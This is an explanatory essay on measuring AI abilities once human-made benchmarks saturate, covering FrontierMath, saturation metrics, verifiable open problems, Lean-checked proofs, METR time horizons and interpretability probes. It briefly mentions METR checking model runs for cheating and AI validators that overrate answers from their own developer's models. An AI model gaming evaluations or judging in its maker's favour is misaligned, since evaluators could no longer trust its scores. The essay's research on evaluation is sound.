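# Measuring AI Capabilities Beyond Human-Made Tests, and the Case for Estimates from Internal Mechanisms

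## How AI abilities are measured and how networks are examined from inside

Researchers mostly measure what an AI system can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare a new model with the last one, and safety teams use them to decide whether a system needs stronger safeguards before release. Benchmarks work as long as people can write tasks that the systems fail and can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is now becoming harder in mathematics, the subject where tests are easiest to score. Other research examines the numbers inside a system, and might eventually provide evidence about its abilities that its answers no longer can.

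### The parts of a benchmark

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is a useful example because its makers have published a lot about how it works and where it went wrong. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson in *FrontierMath* (2024). Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it could not have appeared in a model's training data. Every answer had to be something a program can check, such as an exact integer or a matrix. These answers make up the answer key, which serves as the ground truth, meaning whatever the scorer treats as correct. The problems also had to be "guessproof", meaning that a model that had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. A contributor to the hardest tier recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that, however abstract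 the question, the answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a model to reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The model then submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

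More computing time or better tools can raise the score of an unchanged model. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a system's best performance. A score is therefore only evidence about capability, which is what a system can reliably do when it is set to do it. A low score may just mean that the testers gave the model too little computing time or inadequate tools. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also warns that if a system can improve at a task through repeated attempts after release, tests before release cannot establish an upper limit on what it can do.

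Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, a score that people achieved on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes an experiment in which around forty strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams and had four and a half hours, with internet access, to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on the benchmark, beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the teams did between them, so whether it reached "human level" depends on which of these two results is used as the baseline.

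Human-made tests rely on people to write the tasks, know the answers and judge how hard the tasks are. FrontierMath has had serious trouble with the answers. At launch, second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which had passed expert peer review. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest set, Epoch AI repaired 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had faults that spoiled the answer, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly could have been sure of only 31 points out of 50.

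### From school arithmetic to research mathematics

The difficulty judgements have also become outdated, as a series of mathematics tests shows. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic. MATH, from the same year, draws on high-school competitions. By November 2024 the top models scored above 90% on both, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, while none of the six models they tried could solve more than 2% of FrontierMath. Models then reached high scores on harder competition papers. In December 2025, The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reported that the model scored 100% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, up from 94% for its predecessor.

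FrontierMath remained difficult for only slightly longer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records a best score of 24% after OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had meanwhile added Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. In a description quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI said some of these problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

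The best AI systems could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4 less than eighteen months after its release. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, and in May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, solved 23 of 48 problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, while an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% in September 2026, equivalent to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology report, states that AI systems had solved every problem in the tier at least once by 12 September.

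The improvement looks genuine, although some of the jump between May and the summer must come from the repaired answer key, so scores on the two versions do not belong on one curve. Leaked answers could also have raised scores, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems OpenAI could see with its results on those it could not. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the visible problems and 55% of the hidden ones, the reverse of what cheating would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's models scored almost as high, although Anthropic does not have OpenAI's access to the problems.

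### When scores stop separating models

A benchmark on which several systems score near the top no longer tells them apart, a state called saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error, the amount of difference that chance alone could easily produce on a test of that size:

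R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Here n is the number of test items. The formula uses the square root of n, rather than n itself as in textbook statistics, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the differences between the leading models' scores could be due to chance, and it falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. The index is also high when scores cluster tightly at a low level. The authors call this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead of the others.

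Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to support a general claim. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, but this trend was not significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, which is partly a result of the formula, because more items reduce the standard error. The headline count of "nearly half" also deserves some caution, because replacing the square root of n with n itself left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of five bands, though the ranking from most to least saturated barely changed.

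Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts held up better, and gave the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI as an example. That example no longer holds for the first version of ARC-AGI, on which all five models that OpenAI lists score between 97.5% and 98.5%.

On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the five highest scores in OpenAI's table run from 97.6% down to 73.2%. With 41 problems, the index comes to about 0.18, which counts as low. In September the test could still rank the leading models, but it could measure almost no further improvement in the best one, which is usually the model people worry about.

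The usual remedy is a harder test, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to get more out of the old one by using transcripts, the full records of how models worked through tasks. The researchers kept only correct solutions to easy items, had a language model compare them in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict how well each newer model would do on harder items. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model had the average ability of the older ones. So the way a model solves easy items contains information about how it will do on harder ones. The method was less reliable when a new kind of model appeared. Language models from late 2024, used as judges, underrated the first reasoning models, which work through long chains of thought before answering. In mathematics and science, the predictions failed to beat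 the simple assumption in four of ten periods. Checking the predictions also required harder items with known answers.

Tests that can still measure the best systems are getting scarce. Epoch AI already describes the time-horizon measure from the evaluation group METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, as saturated. Grading is also becoming more laborious. First Proof (2026), a test of research mathematics that asks for written proofs, brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, and the best system got nine right. Unsolved problems can still serve as tests. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on 68 of them and four other models scored zero. But in December, two weeks after a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's internal models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,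 *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described frontier systems as superhuman at solving open problems.

### Weights, activations and three tools

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. For example, an artificial neuron with weights 2 and −1, given the inputs 3 and 1, computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and passes this activation on to other neurons. A large language model has billions of weights or more. For each token of text, it passes a list of thousands of activations through a stack of layers, and the last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

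Developers design the training process but do not set a network's weights by hand, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms, which can be strange. For example, one small network learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

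One way to examine a network is to choose a concept and look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information out of the network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of tense. She runs a thousand sentences through it, half in the past tense and half in the present, and saves the activations from one layer. She fits a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results, so that a positive total means "past". If the classifier is right on 95% of sentences it has never seen, where guessing would give 50%, that layer contains information about tense. This doesn't show that the model *uses* the information. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, which need not be causes.

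Activation patching tests which activations inside a model affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", but replaces the activations at one layer and word with those stored from the first run. Suppose the model normally gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after the first sentence and 2% after the second. If the patched run gives "Paris" 68%, the patch has restored (68 − 2) / (90 − 2), or three quarters, of the difference. Repeating this at other layers and words shows where the model carries the information that determines its answer.

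Both methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. The alternative is to split the network into parts first and then work out what each part does. Single neurons are poor parts for this purpose because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to split the activations into parts that are easier to interpret. It turns a list of, say, 1,000 activations into 16,000 new numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total size of the features. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. If one neuron responds to both legal contracts and cooking recipes, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Sharkey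 and colleagues judge that current methods of this kind lack solid theoretical foundations, so even a feature that is easy to interpret may not be a unit the network uses in its computation.

If people can no longer write or grade the tests, researchers might try to estimate a system's abilities from its internal mechanisms instead. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting how models will act in unseen situations as one of the field's aims, and they think the field still has a long way to go. The tools also depend on what people already know. Somebody had to know, for example, which sentences were in the past tense, that Paris is the capital of France, and what a contract looks like. To estimate an ability that goes beyond what people can check, researchers would have to establish what an internal reading means on cases they understand, and then have some reason to trust it on cases they don't.

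## Which tasks people cannot turn into tests

The case for estimating abilities from internal mechanisms depends partly on the claim that people cannot build tests for abilities beyond their own. This claim is true only for some tasks, because people can often mark an answer they could never have found. To identify the tasks people cannot test, we need to look at which part of a test fails.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, call the breakdown the "post-comprehension regime". They define it as the situation in which the usual ways of building benchmarks no longer measure any significant improvement in the best language models. At least one of four conditions is then true:

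- A1: People cannot reliably write questions that challenge the best models.
- A2: People have no trustworthy answer to score against. Even if a model supplies one, they cannot verify it.
- A3: People cannot judge whether an answer as a whole is right.
- A4: Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one.

Being unable to solve the task is not on the list.

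### Hard to solve, easy to mark

Multiplying the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027 takes a minute with pencil and paper. Finding the two primes from the product alone is harder. The obvious method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, which reaches 1,009 on the 169th attempt. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but trial division would need more attempts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist, but Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that mathematicians believe factoring certain numbers above a certain size, within a set time, would take a general mathematical breakthrough.

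The person setting this test can write as many questions as she likes and make them harder by adding digits. She knows every answer because she chose the primes first, and she can check any response with one multiplication. None of the four conditions applies, even though no person could do the task.

The test works because an answer can be easier to check than to find. Computer scientists study this gap in the P versus NP problem. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) explains the intuitive form of the problem, which asks whether a computer can efficiently find every answer that it can efficiently verify. Most researchers expect that it cannot, and Aaronson puts his confidence in this at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). If he is right, some problems will always have answers that are quick to check but slow to find, no matter which computer or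 AI system is used.

Nobody has proved that factoring is one of these problems, and beliefs about difficulty are sometimes wrong. Aaronson had briefly lowered his figure after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain computations have to be. If an AI system found a fast way to factor, we could still mark its answers correctly, but the test would become too easy.

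Someone setting a factoring problem can start from the answer and work backwards to the question, which most tasks don't allow. Working backwards is much harder when the answer is a proof or a drug. But a factoring score measures very little besides factoring ability.

### Problems that nobody has solved

People can set a problem without knowing the answer if a program can check proposed answers. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026, works this way. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve each problem, and each comes with a custom verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Usually the task is to construct a mathematical object that nobody could find by trying every possibility.

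One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half the positions. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill the grid, too many to search. A laptop can check a proposed grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. On 12 August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

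The problem had no answer key but still worked as a test. Lacking an answer does little by itself to prevent testing, and Marro and colleagues' A2 allows for this by requiring that people also be unable to verify an answer once they have one.

A failure on an open problem is hard to interpret because the problem may have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. From rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of its 50 problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the verifiers could accept. A perfect system might therefore score anywhere from 30 to 45, which is an example of A4. Epoch AI has already withdrawn one problem, about stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients, because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough to check exists.

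People also misjudge how much a solution would be worth. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem that AI solved was a conjecture from 2019. One of the two people who posed it had tried several times to settle it and rated it "Moderately Interesting". Epoch AI later removed it from the set because it was not notable enough. It removed two other problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

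Programmatic checks also restrict the subject matter. The problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and towards questions that ask for a concrete object or algorithm. Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at this kind of problem. Success on the set would therefore be weaker evidence that AI can answer the many important mathematical questions that require a proof.

### Proofs that no person has read

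Proofs can also be checked automatically. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step against fixed logical rules. In November 2026, it was used to check a result that people had sought since the late 1970s.

VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, the two differ only in the signs of their terms. The determinant can be computed quickly using additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot, because the number of steps required must eventually outgrow every polynomial in the grid's size n.

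Anthropic proved that computing the permanent takes at least exp(κ(log n)^(4/3)) steps, where κ is a positive constant. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, because n^k equals exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. It is still well below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes. Later the same day, OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs cover every number system except those in which addition and subtraction are the same operation, where the permanent equals the determinant.

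*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long with 73,000 lines of Lean, and that OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines. No mathematician had read Anthropic's proof in full when 张 (2026) reported on it two days later for a Chinese science newspaper, in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Mathematicians didn't need to read the whole proof to score it. Aaronson judges that Lean certifies the proofs to a standard well above what journals normally demand.

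Marro and colleagues had expected less from formal proof. They argue that if a formal proof is short enough for people to inspect, they could have checked it informally, and if it is too long, they have to trust the AI system they were trying to evaluate. The second claim looks wrong, because with 73,000 lines of Lean, people trust the checker, which is the same program whoever wrote the proof. Lean's developers did find a fault in the checker that could have let through a false proof, but this is a much smaller risk than trusting an AI system.

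Their other two objections are stronger. Many important tasks are hard to formalise, and a formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that this theorem is the one people care about, since a definition might differ slightly from the intended one or someone might have added an extra assumption by mistake.

This matters most when the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026),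 a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advised readers to run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and reported that nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's release. By then, OpenAI had retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

People can fix this by settling the statement first. FrontierMath Erdős does this for 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose from 652 open ones. Software translated some of the statements into Lean, and Bloom personally reviewed those translations. The other statements came from an existing public library. A program then accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the trusted statement or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the one-sidedness of the verifiers because a model also earns credit for disproving a conjecture. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had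 been resolved, most of them by systems working outside the benchmark's official runs.

Even a two-sided test can include a question that no system could answer. The Busy Beaver number BB(230) is the longest time that any program of a certain tiny size can run before stopping. It has a definite value, but Aaronson reported in a blog update of 19 October 2026 that this value cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A model asked for such a proof would fail, however capable it was.

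### Scores with no known maximum

Some tasks can be scored without knowing the best answer. If two AI systems plan delivery routes through the same 60 towns, anyone can add up the distances and see that a route of 4,170 kilometres is better than one of 4,210, without knowing the shortest possible route. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends tests of this kind for systems that have surpassed the best people. Its examples include AlgoTune, which measures how much a system can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, which measures how well a system can do the later training of other AI models. Both can include a human baseline, and a system that beats it can keep improving its score.

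These tests can rank systems well beyond human level, but they provide little more than a ranking. If scores stop rising, the systems may have stopped improving, or their answers may be close to the best possible one, which nobody knows. The size of an improvement is also hard to interpret, since cutting the route from 4,170 to 4,169 kilometres could be trivial or extraordinary. Epoch AI faced this issue with the open problems that ask for a new record. Once a model breaks the original record, it marks the problem as solved and treats any further record as unofficial, because few people will have tried to beat the new one and its difficulty is harder to judge.

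### Unsolved questions without a sure check

Most questions that people want answered have neither a verifier nor a natural score. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test from such questions. They started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They filtered these by age, views and votes, used language models to remove questions that were vague or easy, and had people review what was left. The final 500 questions range from mathematics to science fiction and old computers.

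Language models served as validators to screen the answers. A typical validator first tries to infer the question from the answer alone, to see whether the answer addresses what the person asked. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the whole answer is correct. It makes each check three times, and an answer has to pass every time.

To find out how often these verdicts are right, Nie and colleagues tried several validators on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers. Their recall figures imply that 65 of the 500 answers in the trial were correct. When they simply asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge each answer, it accepted 59 of the 65 correct ones and 386 wrong ones. The most precise validator, which required two models to agree, accepted 40 answers, 16 of them correct.

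This filter is useful because it raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 40%, so human reviewers would waste less time, though it also discarded 49 correct answers. Its verdicts are not reliable, since they were right 85.4% of the time and rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time.

Nie and colleagues had hoped to exploit the gap between solving questions and checking answers. They report that OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets a yes-or-no judgment right half the time. Better evidence for the gap is that, as models improved, their accuracy in judging rose faster than their accuracy in answering.

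Of the 500 unsolved questions, 144 received at least one answer that passed validation. People checked 91 of these and found that 10 had a correct answer. Wrong answers often cited references that do not exist. The checked sample probably understates the validators' accuracy, since it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. But even if all 53 unchecked questions had correct answers, the total would be 63 of 144, less than half. The models were from 2025, and current ones would presumably be better at both answering questions and validating answers.

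The weak validators in the exam trial did not even put models in the right order. Four of the five models compared came first under one validator or another, and several validators overrated answers from their own developer's models. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by answers that people have confirmed.

People may find it easier to judge one alleged mistake than a whole answer. Marro and colleagues point out that even if nobody can certify a 50-page proof, many people could check whether one step follows from the one before. Their protocol for ranking models relies on this. A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer may also contain errors that nobody finds.

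### When experts write the answer key

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that in many fields we won't notice when AI systems become far better than the best people, because we judge the systems against human answers. He expects mathematics to be an exception, since people can check proofs they could not have found, and the November proofs support this. His other cases are more troubling, and measurement fails in a different way in each.

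The first involves chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a computer's moves, and their grades would have ranked programs sensibly for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and about ten years later the programs were better than any person. From then on, a brilliant move could look like a mistake to grandmasters. This is A2, because the experts' answers were no longer a reliable answer key. Chess itself remained easy to test, because programs can play one another and the rules determine who wins.

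In medicine, an AI system might find cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. Suppose doctors mark 10 scans out of 100 as cancerous, and the system flags the same 10 plus three more. The three extra flags count as false alarms if the doctors' judgments are the answer key. If all three patients turn out a year later to have had cancer, the system was right about all 13 and the doctors missed three. This is another case of A2, and the solution is to wait and follow up the patients. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother, in which case the system would keep a lower score than one that only matched the doctors.

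In Manheim's hardest case, an AI system recommends a drug that the textbooks advise against for a patient, but that would work better. The doctors refuse to give it, so the outcome that could prove the system right never happens, however long we wait (A3). He concludes that we "would not be able to tell at all", which goes a little too far, because a clinical trial could show whether the drug works better. But somebody would first have to think the drug promising enough to test, which is less likely when doctors already reject it.

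### Running out of questions

Condition A1 is that people cannot write hard enough questions. So far, the obstacle has mostly been the amount of labor required. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours turning 1,300 ideas into 60 research tasks, or more than 500 hours per task. The best system tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 71.8 with full instructions and 51.6 when it had to choose its own methods. So people could still write tasks that separated strong systems, but few groups could supply that much expert labor. Programs can generate questions with less labor in formal subjects. In other subjects, Marro and colleagues argue, making a question longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than it adds difficulty.

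Open problems are easier to collect, because people have already written them down. But AI systems are using them up quickly, and each solved problem becomes less useful as a test once its solution can enter a later model's training data.

Benchmarks also miss abilities that nobody has thought to test. Epoch AI's staff once laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked AI systems which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Anyone could have run this test earlier and found the weakness. Benchmarks can miss strengths in the same way.

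In Manheim's example, people know about the ability but never let the system use it. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they have to keep to the speed limit. They might also be safer than people at much higher speeds, but the accident figures wouldn't show it. None of the four conditions applies here, since people could test this with a closed track and a stopwatch. More tests can reduce this kind of ignorance, but they can't rule out abilities they don't cover.

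### Where the claim holds

A human-constructible test consists of tasks that people can pose and score with justified confidence, using ordinary tools if necessary. People therefore cannot turn a task into a test only if they cannot state it precisely enough to set it, or cannot reliably score an answer in the time available. The score can come from an answer the setter chose in advance, a program, a proof checker, a measured quantity, a contest or an observed outcome, and any one of these is enough even if nobody can do the task.

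When people can score a success but can't tell whether a task is possible, a pass is still evidence of ability, but a failure may only mean that the task was impossible.

Fewer tasks are untestable than are beyond human ability, and some of the untestable ones are part of ordinary professional work. One example is advising on a policy whose effects take decades to appear and which nobody can compare with the alternative. Another is much ethical reasoning, where critics may never agree on what counts as an error. On tasks like these, an AI system could go from slightly better than the experts to far better, and the experts might mark it down for disagreeing with them.

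## What a score says when the hardest tasks run out

A saturated benchmark cannot distinguish between the best systems, even if its answer key is flawless. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows how much we can still learn from a perfect score.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory gives each test-taker an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its simplest form,

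P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Only the differences matter, since adding 3 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

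Suppose a system passes ten tasks of difficulty 4. A system with an ability of 6.5 has a 92% chance of passing each task and about a 45% chance of passing all ten. A system with an ability of 10 has about a 98% chance of passing all ten. The stronger system is only about twice as likely to get a perfect score, even though its odds of passing any one task are 33 times as high. The fit keeps improving slightly as ability rises, so the best-fitting ability is infinite and the result sets no upper bound.

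Passing all ten tasks does set a lower limit on ability. A system with an ability of 5.05 would pass all ten only 5% of the time, so anything weaker is implausible. If the system passed 100 tasks of the same difficulty instead, the lower limit would rise to about 7.5, but there would still be no upper limit. A single failure among the original ten would do more to limit the estimate from above. The best estimate would then be 6.2, and that result would be 16 times as likely at an ability of 6.2 as at 10.

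An upper bound on capability therefore has to come from tasks the model fails, and the bound will be too low if the model failed because of poor elicitation or a broken task.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same method to put models on a single scale based on results from many benchmarks, but its units have no everyday meaning. METR chose a unit that people already understand, the time a person needs to do the task.

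### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. It then runs the model on each task several times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve:

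P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula is item response theory with the logarithm of h as the ability, the logarithm of t as the difficulty, and β as an added slope.

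METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and that models usually finish much faster than humans. People often misread it as the length of time a model can work on its own. The tasks need little background knowledge, so a "two-hour task" would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and perhaps much less for someone who knows the project.

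Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ a lot in difficulty for a model. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the measure, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, one of 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023 and every 89 days counting only those since 2024.

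### When models outgrew the tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the others. No task is longer than 30 hours.

Including more long tasks brings the upper bound much closer to the estimate. The previous version had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the top of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, it was 2.3 times the estimate.

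Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, was too strong even for the longer list of tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval reached about 60 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

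METR later tested how much the 12-hour figure depended on choices in the analysis. In one test, it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few careless mistakes on such tasks make the slope gentler, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If there had been more long tasks, the model's failures on them would have kept the curve from shifting this way.

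Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, since Opus 4.6 did especially well on five public tasks about optimising machine-learning code.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because the highest of many noisy estimates tend to have upward errors. A rough correction for this gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. All these figures are inside the published interval, but they show that the central estimate could easily be a third too high.

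In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate above that limit can be read as little more than "at least 16 hours".

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own tests, reported in the company's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model). Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, and the article infers that the model's horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. Three tasks are weak evidence for this, because a model that succeeds on only one in five such tasks would still complete at least two of three about 10% of the time.

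### The price of longer tasks

The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but this is expensive because people have to be timed doing them. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The work also takes months, during which the models keep improving.

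Longer tasks may also be worse tests. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that most jobs of more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. A programmer on a three-week project will normally ask colleagues questions and change the plan as she learns more. Turning the project into a self-contained test removes much of what makes it hard.

*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid new human timings. It estimates task difficulty from AI models' results, matches this scale to tasks with known human times, and uses the match to predict times for new tasks. This could make medium-length tasks much cheaper to add. It is less promising at the frontier, because when every model passes a task or every model fails it, the results give only a limit on its difficulty. For tasks longer than any that people have timed, the predictions also depend on the assumption that the match still holds.

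### Does human time measure difficulty?

The time horizon assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They gave each task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The family effect allows for groups of similar tasks that are all harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for single tasks.

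The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

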